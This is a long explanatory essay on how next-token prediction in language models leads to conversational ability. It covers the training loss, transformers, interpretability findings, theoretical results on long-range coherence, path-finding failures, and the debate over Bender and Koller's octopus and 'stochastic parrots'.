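# How next-token prediction leads to conversation, and how far anyone understands it

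## Next-token prediction, and four questions about how it leads to conversation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It is a neural network, which means that its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models mostly on one task, predicting what comes next in a stretch of text. The finished assistants answer questions, accept corrections and keep track of who said what over a long exchange, although nobody wrote rules for any of this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers disagree about how far the training task explains the assistants' abilities, and about what a proper explanation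 would contain.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, while a rarer word is split into pieces that may not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a widely used tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The tokenizer then replaces these pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291, and the model receives only the numbers.

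Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and computes a cost, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, 0.25 costs 1.39 and 0.01 costs 4.61. (The unit is the nat.) The loss is the average of these costs over all N predicted tokens:

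$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a transcript in the training text has one person asking "Is it raining?" and another replying "Yes, it is". With invented but plausible probabilities, the reply costs the model this much:

| Token in the reply | Probability given to it | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| , | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| it | 0.5 | 0.69 |
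| is | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The total is about 3.0 and the average 0.75. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the total is also minus the logarithm of 0.05, the probability the model gave to the whole reply. Lowering the loss on transcripts therefore means raising the probability the model gives to the replies people actually made.

The loss on "Yes" was high, but the model was not wrong to give it a probability of only 0.25, since "No" would have been equally good English. If "Yes" follows questions of this sort six times in ten and "No" the other four, the best a model can do without further clues is to give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its average loss will still be 0.67 nats, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero. The formula also doesn't measure truth or politeness, and the loss would be the same if the person in the transcript was lying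 about the weather. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes in an explainer that next-token prediction supplies no direct labels for factual correctness, helpfulness or following instructions.

Next-token prediction needs no human labeling, because the text already contains the correct answers. A passage of five tokens yields four predictions, each of which can be checked against the token that follows. Developers can therefore train on a large part of the public internet.

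### How the model predicts, learns and writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step first moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give every earlier token and mixes in their contents in those proportions. Keller and Eisenmann's example is the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sport, and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added. At the end, the model converts the vector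 at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

The weights, the adjustable numbers that govern all this, start out random. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. For each weight, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and the program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

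$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

θ stands for all the weights and η for the step size. The program repeats this update on batch after batch of text. The update rule contains nothing about grammar, speakers or taking turns.

A predictor of this kind generates text by running in a loop. A small program picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers can adjust a setting called temperature to make the program pick unlikely tokens more or less often. Each prediction depends on the tokens already picked, so if the first token after "Is it raining?" is "No", "it isn't" becomes more likely to follow.

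With the right prompt, such a loop already answers questions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses the example "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named". The most likely continuation is the actress's name, which is the answer.

### Pre-training and post-training

Everything so far describes pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues text, which is not quite the same as doing what someone asks. CSET explains that a base model can write a Python function if the prompt says one comes next, but probably would not give a useful answer to a polite request for it. On the open web, a request may well be followed by another request or by a complaint about the first.

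Post-training consists of the later phases that turn a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example dialogues in which an assistant does as the user asks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. More recently, developers have also trained models to write intermediate "reasoning" tokens before the answer. Instruction tuning normally keeps the next-token loss but changes the training text, often counting only the assistant's tokens in the loss, while reinforcement learning replaces that loss with a score for the output.

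*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, said that prediction alone might not be enough. It pointed out that GPT-3's training objective weights every token equally, so in the reply about the rain, the comma counts for as much as the "Yes". It suggested learning an objective from humans, and reinforcement learning, as next steps. Today's assistants have had both pre-training and post-training, so a conversation with one of them doesn't show what next-token prediction does by itself.

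### Looking inside a trained model

Anyone with a model's weights can read every number in it at every step, but it is hard to explain what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that studies a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what computation it performs.

One of the simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect some property of the text, such as whether the current sentence is a question. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers need an intervention, in which they deliberately change the internal activity and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

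Both tools need something to measure or change, and single neurons turned out to be a poor choice because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as a topic or a mood. A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction, and the overlap would do little harm if only a few features were active at a time. Researchers still dispute whether large models work this way.

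If they do, the way to find features is to undo the overlap, which is what a sparse autoencoder is for. It is a second, smaller program trained on the first one's activity. An encoder turns an activity vector h into a much longer list z, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from it. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in z, which pushes most of its entries to zero. Each remaining entry is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the passages where it is most active.

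A circuit is a set of features that act on one another to carry out a step of computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that had 30 million features. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the trace ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for an intermediate "Texas" step than a probe could have given, though the trace also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

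### Four questions in one

"Do we understand how next-token prediction leads to conversation?" sounds like one question, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from people answering different parts of it. It contains at least these four:

1. Why would a low loss on human text require the ability to converse?
2. Why does training actually reach weights that have the ability?
3. What mechanism does the finished model use?
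4. Which abilities appear at what scale, meaning what size of model and what amount of text and computing power?

Researchers who study minds and animals have drawn similar distinctions for decades. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr's levels leave out how the system came to be. The biologist Niko Tinbergen had already included that in 1963, when he proposed asking what an animal behaviour is for, what produces it, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies his questions to AI. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers who study the insides of models mostly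 describe which computations a model performs and seldom ask why those computations developed.

A simple addition problem shows how the four questions differ. Suppose a user asks an assistant for 36 + 59 and it replies 95.

It is fairly clear why a low loss would require this. In text, "36+59=" is nearly always followed by "95", and a model that puts its probability elsewhere has a higher loss. Addition also helps in less obvious places. Lindsey and colleagues found one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features active in a bibliography, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. But this argument only establishes what the model should output, and not how it should compute it. There are just 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a model that had memorised them all would have an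 equally low loss on them.

Finding the mechanism requires looking inside the model, and Lindsey and colleagues partly worked it out that way. In their trace, one set of features estimates the sum as roughly 92, while another works out only the last digit, using a memorised entry that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The two combine to give 95. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for two nines in the bibliography example, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in schools, but the trace had not shown that method. A model's own explanation is therefore not a reliable guide to its mechanism. The team reports that tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

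None of this explains why training produced a rough estimate plus an exact last digit rather than carrying or a full table of sums. Lindsey and colleagues call the circuits a "more mysterious result of backpropagation". Other networks have learned other methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned addition on a clock face, where the count starts again after the highest number. It did so using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only afterwards.

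In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that the architecture, data, objective and update rule can all be inspected. But they concede that no unified framework yet explains why training works as well as it does, because these parts interact in ways too complex for present mathematics. They are optimistic that a theory is on its way. Researchers have found regularities in the order in which models learn. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes experiments in which the predictions of small models first resembled simple word frequencies, then the statistics of word pairs, then those of longer and longer runs of words. This is a useful description of how training proceeds, but it would not have led anyone to expect the last-digit trick.

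Scale is different because researchers can chart its effects without knowing the mechanism behind them. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 models of increasing size on 6 times 4. The smallest models put some probability on small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger ones gave more probability to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave a high probability to 24. The loss on the right answer fell smoothly as size increased, even though the models' answers seemed to pass through stages.

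In tests of two-digit addition by Brown and colleagues, the full GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, got every sum right, while the next size down, with 13 billion, fell far short. But *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that base models with only 7 to 9 billion weights scored 98.5 per cent or better on simple addition, so size alone evidently does not determine when an ability appears. Skill at short sums also does not reliably extend to long ones. In the tests in *AI-rithmetic* (2026), most of the models, which included GPT-5 and other leading systems of 2025, made errors on numbers of about 20 digits when they had no calculator or code to help. More than half of every model's mistakes came from mishandled carries or misaligned digits.

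As Biderman and colleagues note, developers can forecast a planned model's loss reasonably well from its size and computing budget. They have also had some success forecasting performance on particular benchmarks, but forecasting abilities in general remains an open problem. A laboratory can therefore know roughly what loss its next model will reach without knowing what the model will be able to do or how it will do it.

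All four questions are harder to answer for conversation than for addition, starting with the one about the loss. Only one continuation of "36+59=" is right, but dozens of replies could follow "Is it raining?", and a model could lower its loss somewhat just by learning a stock of common ones. The argument from the training objective has to start with whether those common replies would lower the loss enough.

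## The view that the training objective explains the ability

A model can lower its loss by learning stock replies, and lower it further by using the context. Suppose people in the training transcripts answer "Is it raining?" with "Yes" 60% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when the person replying has just come in and shaken out an umbrella. On the umbrella transcripts, a model that always gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.53 nats, while one that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20. Lowering the loss therefore favours weights that connect the umbrella with the rain. The same goes for anything else earlier in the text that bears on the reply, such as what the speakers know, what they want and whether one of them has been joking.

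Some researchers think the training objective explains most of a model's ability to converse. In their view, text comes from people who know things, want things and answer one another, so a model can predict it very well only by keeping track of what those people know, what they want and how they respond to each other.

### The argument in its advocates' words

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* that a table of common phrases is enough for mediocre prediction, such as suggesting "chips" after "fish and". But the best possible prediction requires more, he argues, because a system that has not understood a question will be bad at predicting the first word of the answer. Hinton concludes that training language models to predict the next word "forces them to understand what's being said".

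Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, illustrated this view with a detective novel in a 2023 conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Predicting the murderer's name when the detective announces it on the last page requires a grasp of the plot, the clues and the characters' motives. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and held that a network which predicts it accurately learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". That process includes people, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he argued that their thoughts, feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token prediction. In a talk transcribed by Stanford eCorner (2023), he applied the idea to conversation, saying that a network can reply because it "can narrow down the possibilities correctly from its understanding".

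He had some evidence. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons turned out to track whether the review was favourable. Models trained only on text also rank red as closer to orange than to blue. The writer Robert Wright (2026) notes in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* that nobody gives a language model anything like a dictionary, yet by the end of training it has a workable system for representing what words mean.

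*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a mid-2026 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, takes the argument further with an example it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of a disease that none of them understands. In one, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record the fever, but a model has to predict it, and doing so reliably would require something like a theory of the disease. Predicting a text can therefore be harder than writing it, and the predictor's ability is not obviously limited by the writers' intelligence.

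In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) argues that prediction can pick up causes without experiments because a huge body of text can partly take their place. The same words appear in many different contexts, so training can reveal which changes in context affect the next word and which do not, much as an experimenter learns by varying one condition at a time. Pietsch adds that the structure a model finds in text matches the world only if the training text is well chosen.

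Sutskever also puts the argument in terms of compression. This version builds on the work of the mathematician Claude Shannon, who showed in 1948 that an ideal code uses about −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p. The model in the earlier example gave the reply "Yes, it is" a probability of 0.05, so that reply would take 4.3 bits. The loss therefore also measures the size of the compressed text, and a model with a lower loss could store the same text in less space. Good compression has to exploit every regularity in the data, or as Sutskever puts it, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

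### What the loss measures

The mathematics behind this is short. Let p be the true distribution of text, meaning the probability that people write each possible passage of n tokens, and let q be the model's distribution. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, include a proof that the expected loss L splits into two parts:

$$n\,L(q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

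$$H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\log p(x), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

E is the average over the passages people write. H is the entropy, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using q when the true distribution is p. If "Yes" and "No" have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, its average loss is 0.98 nats, of which 0.67 is entropy and 0.31 is divergence.

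The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are identical. It also adds up token by token, by the chain rule of probability:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<i}\sim p}\; D\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)$$

So a model with no excess loss on any single token also assigns every whole passage its true probability. If it generates dialogues by sampling one token at a time, they appear in the same proportions as in human writing. A perfect predictor of dialogue would therefore converse as the people in the text do, whether or not it understands what they say. It would also misremember, change the subject and lie as often as they do. Sutskever accepts this and relies on later training to make a model truthful and helpful.

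### What a low average can hide

Small imperfections in real models add up over a long passage. If a model's loss is only 0.01 nats per token above the entropy, the excess over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a typical real passage of that length is about 22,000 times as probable under the true distribution as under the model.

Two models can have the same average excess loss even though only one would be pleasant to talk to. That model might be slightly wrong about synonyms everywhere, which no reader would notice. The other might be perfect except for one token in every thousand, where it fails to track who asked the question and gives the right word 1/22,000 of the probability it should have.

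Sutskever's own example has this difficulty. If the novel is 100,000 tokens long and there are eight suspects, a model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, on the murderer's name. Averaged over the whole book, that is about 0.00002 nats per token. Identifying the murderer therefore lowers the average loss, but by much less than predicting the commas correctly.

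Sceptics also argue that errors snowball. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that this concerns how a model generates text rather than what it has learned. If the model's individual predictions are good, a program that checks its output and backtracks could still get a sound answer from it. The calculation also assumes that there is only one right continuation, as there is for a sum, but a conversation can usually continue in several acceptable ways.

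Cao and Vempala tackle the gap between single tokens and long passages directly. They imagine a distinguisher, a program that reads the start of a real document and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. It might output 1 whenever a reply contradicts something earlier, for example. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones. If δ is the model's excess loss per token, the advantage can be at most

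$$\sqrt{k\,\delta/2}$$

With an excess of 0.01 nats, this limit reaches 1 at 200 tokens. The advantage can never exceed 1, so beyond that length the low loss guarantees nothing. For the limit to stay below 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, the excess could be no more than 0.00002 nats, which is about how much the murderer's name affected the loss.

Their theorem avoids this problem because it depends on whether the loss could still be lowered, not on how low it is. If a distinguisher has an advantage of α, the model can be improved by taking each block of k tokens, making the continuations that the distinguisher flags less probable by a factor of e^(−α), and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Cao and Vempala prove that this lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/4k, and that a moderately larger network can carry it out. So if the best network of the next size up does not improve the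 loss by at least ε²/4k, no distinguisher of bounded size and running time has an advantage above ε. The loss can only fall by that much a limited number of times, so developers who pick a size at random from a wide enough range have at least a 90 per cent chance of picking one where the next size up improves the loss by less than that. They don't need to know what the distinguisher looks for. The required network size grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document.

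This is a real answer to the worry that a one-step objective ignores coherence. If a short program can detect a long-range fault, then removing the fault lowers the next-token loss, and the minimum for a suitable network size will not contain it. But the theorem has demanding conditions:

- It covers recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward, and not the transformers behind today's assistants.
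- It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a given size. Gradient descent comes with no such guarantee.
- The loss in question is the expected loss over the true distribution. Cao and Vempala leave open how much actual text a developer would need.
- The running time is exponential in k, because the network in the proof tries out every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of just 20, there are about 10⁹⁴ of them.

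Some of that running time is probably unavoidable. Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone writing such a sentence can choose the primes first and multiply them, but the predictor has to factor the number, which is thought to be infeasible for large enough numbers. The bat farmer's fever poses the same kind of problem. AGI Friday concludes from that example that prediction sets no clear upper limit on a model's ability, but the example also means that no feasible network may be able to match the perfect predictor.

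### How a one-step loss trains features that only help later

Another, more mechanical puzzle is why training on the next token would make a model encode information that is useful mainly for later tokens. When a model processes "Is" in "Is it raining?", it only has to predict "it". Encoding that a question has begun may not help much with that prediction, but it will matter a few tokens later, when the model has to predict the reply.

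Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless at some position if an optimal predictor of the very next token could do without it. They then split the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, into three parts for any given position and layer:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

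The direct part comes from the loss on the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from the losses on later tokens. When the model predicts "Yes", its attention steps read the vector at "Is", so the loss on "Yes" also flows back through attention and adjusts the computation at "Is". The shared part exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a computation lowers the loss at one position, the model will carry it out at other positions too.

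Rofin and colleagues used two methods to find out which part of the gradient produces a given feature. In the first, they removed a part during training. "Myopic" training blocks the gradient from later losses to earlier positions, which rules out pre-caching, and using separate weights for early and late positions rules out sharing. In the second, they trained a small model normally, located a feature with a probe, and then repeated the training from the same random start with the same data in the same order. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form, then added up these amounts for each part.

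In one toy task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated whichever tokens had most often followed the letter A. A model needs to track what follows each A during the random half, even though this doesn't help it predict the next token there. Models with normal training learned the task, but myopic ones could not. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, the direct part contributed nothing measurable to how the model represented squares that didn't affect the next legal move. The other two parts did contribute, and the model also represented those squares, though less accurately than the rest.

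The language results are more mixed. On simple children's stories, myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal models, so on average they gave the right token less than half the probability that normal models did. But probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both. Of the features studied, only a token's position in the whole story clearly depended on pre-caching.

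Rofin and colleagues could not retrain a large model, so they removed features from Google's Gemma 2 one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The features that mainly affected one or the other tended to concern computer code or other formal structure. They also tested whether pre-cached features explain why researchers can partly predict upcoming tokens from a model's current activity, and found that the more a feature served later tokens, the less it contributed to these predictions. The predictions apparently work just because neighbouring tokens need similar features. They are therefore poor evidence that a model is planning its reply, even though training can reward preparation through the gradient.

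### A task on which next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which that reward dries up. The model sees a list of connections between numbered points and has to write out the route from a start to a goal. The connections form a star, with several arms leading out from the start. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three arms:

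| Arm | Points in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 2, 7 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 10, 6 |

The model receives only a scrambled list of the nine connections ("9 1", "10 6", "8 2" and so on) and the request to go from 4 to 7. The right answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. An easy way to find it is to start at 7 and trace the connections backwards.

During training, the model predicts each point given the correct earlier points, a practice called teacher forcing. Once it has been given the 8, it can find the 2 by looking for the connection that begins with 8. Only predicting the 8 requires looking ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pre-trained GPT-2, and a different kind of network called Mamba on 200,000 such graphs until they got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than picking an arm at random. When given a wrong first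 point, they nearly always followed that arm correctly to its end.

They propose that the model soon predicts all the later points correctly with the lookup trick, so those points no longer help it learn to trace backwards. Only the loss on the first point remains, and it gives no partial credit, because a procedure with one faulty step does as badly as a guess. They call the trick a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

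The failure would barely raise the average loss. With two arms of 1,000 points each, the model's loss would be 0.69 nats on the first point and zero on the rest, an average of 0.0007 nats per token, yet it would still go the wrong way half the time. The token it fails on is the first word of an answer, which is where Hinton says that prediction forces understanding.

Next-token predictors can represent any distribution, by the chain rule, so the failure is not a limit on what they can represent. The models in the experiment learned the task when they had to write the route backwards, from goal to start. Frydenlund later repeated the original set-up with two to five arms, eleven runs each, and every run failed. Training on the first point alone also failed, so the trick does not directly interfere with learning; the model lacks useful training signal. But when Frydenlund kept each arm's connections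 together and in order, and put the request before the graph, every run succeeded with ordinary next-token training, so part of the difficulty evidently comes from scrambling the list of connections.

Other researchers have changed the objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) also found that plain next-token training failed, but a model that also learned the order of the tokens ahead perfectly solved the version with five arms of length five. Predicting several tokens at once was not enough in that study. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports success rates close to 100 per cent from training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, by contrast, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that predicting several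 tokens at once beat next-token training on path-finding, number puzzles and logic problems. They also proved that in a simplified two-layer transformer, this training leads the model to look at the goal first and work backwards.

The most relevant fix for conversation may be the one in *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), which rearranges the training text so that hints about what is coming appear earlier, without changing the model or the objective. If that is enough, much depends on the order in which the text presents information. In human dialogue, people often think out loud, which puts the steps before the conclusion, but they also often think silently and then say "No" straight away. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the path-finding problem occurs in stories, because a writer may need to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page, but they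 have not tested this conjecture.

### From the best predictor to a trained one

The entropy argument establishes what the best predictor of human dialogue would do, but "best" means best on the true distribution of text, and developers only have a sample. In a finite collection where no long context occurs twice, a lookup table that has memorised everything gets a loss of almost zero but has no reply to a new question. Similarly, the path-finding models scored perfectly on the training graphs and guessed on the rest. Language models do better, since people have conversations with them that occur nowhere in the training text. But the objective alone doesn't explain why training found weights that generalise when others would have scored as well on the sample. Sutskever said in a later interview, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models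 "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The argument also doesn't establish how a model comes to predict well. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, objects to Hinton's claim from his own experience. In research meetings he often answers by association, because a problem reminds him of an earlier one, and these answers are frequently useful. He only occasionally stops to reason a problem through, which he regards as a different activity. Hinton could reply that association will eventually predict less well than reasoning would. That is right for the best possible predictor, because its predictions must reflect any fact that changes what people would say next. But a trained model falls some way short of that, and the argument doesn't rule out that it predicts as well as it does mostly by association.

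## The view that a language model only predicts words

Some critics hold that a language model has only associations. It is trained to predict which strings of characters tend to follow which, and some of those strings are people's conversations, so a program that gets very good at the task will produce fluent conversation. On this deflationary view, the fluency is to be expected from mimicry and is no sign that the program grasps what the words mean. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti took this view of GPT-3 in 2020, writing that the model "does not do what it is not supposed to do". *Imitating Imitation* quotes the passage in order to dispute it. In 2025 the journalist Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models make "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper quotes him with some exasperation in The Argument's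 *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026).

### The octopus and the bear

The most careful argument for the view comes from two computational linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) It grew out of a long dispute on Twitter in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, and it won a prize at the field's main conference. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a text file. Meaning, M, is a relation between expressions and what people use them to convey:

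$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, which are about something outside language, such as wanting a window open. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The argument then runs:

1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict strings receives the expressions and nothing from the other side of the relation.
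3. No learner can work out a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

The octopus thought experiment is meant to support step 3. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

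How long the deception lasts depends on what A wants to talk about. The octopus can manage small talk by varying B's old phrases. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how B's copy turned out, the octopus cannot build one, because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It may still reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may be satisfied with that, but Bender and Koller say that A alone would then have given the reply its meaning. They argue that the octopus must fail when a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon.

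In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a plea for help from someone who was being chased by a bear and had only sticks. GPT-2 continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" In an appendix, they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict strings, would also be unable to do the sum.

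That prediction was out of date before the conference met. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 got a perfect score on two-digit sums when given some solved examples in the prompt. Current assistants answer the bear question with the usual advice for hikers. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* cites the sum as a favourite example and adds that "goalposts have since shifted slightly".

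Bender and Koller's defenders can reasonably reply that the octopus had only two people's telegrams to learn from, whereas GPT-3 had hundreds of billions of tokens. An octopus that had tapped every cable in the world would have intercepted many messages about bears, and could pass on what people say about them without knowing what a bear is. But if that is right, neither prompt was a test of meaning, and the story no longer identifies any conversation in which a learner of pure form must reveal that it doesn't understand.

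### Parrots and their readers

The view got its slogan a year later from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Most of the paper concerns problems with ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their training text. Its best-known sentence describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" refers to the element of chance.

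The claim that a language model stitches together stored sequences of words is wrong if taken literally. Older language models did store short runs of words, with counts of how often each occurred. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the standard reason why this method cannot handle long runs: modelling runs of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10⁵⁰ separate numbers. No model has anywhere near that many weights, and a smaller table of only the runs in the training text would fail on new ones. OpenAI also searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions used in its tests and found only 17, though the model got about 80 per cent of such sums right. *Imitating Imitation* also argues, against Floridi and Chiriatti, that GPT-3 can do some arithmetic it did not copy.

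In a close reading of the parrot passage, Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that two of the paper's authors have published updates on it this year. *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article by Bender (2026), gives a stronger restatement that leaves out the stitching and concentrates on the reader. Drawing on research in linguistics, she argues that people understand a sentence by using what they know about the speaker to work out what that person must have been trying to convey, rather than simply unpacking a meaning from the words. Making sense of language therefore involves imagining a mind behind it, and people do this by reflex even when a machine produced the text.

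Bender cites as a precedent ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966. It used simple rules to turn statements into questions, so "You hate me" might get the reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists discussed using it to make therapy more widely available. Bender grants that today's models are more complex, but holds that they too are "only manipulating linguistic form".

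ELIZA does show that a person's impression of a chat is weak evidence about the program behind it, and this would be true even if a later program understood every word. But a reader's generosity cannot explain why a model adds correctly. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Someone guessing the sum of two numbers below 100 could do no better than to say 99 every time, the most common total, and would be right once in a hundred tries. GPT-3 was right every time. Bender may mean only that the loss does not reward truth as such, but a model's answers can still be reliably true where the true answer is also the most likely text.

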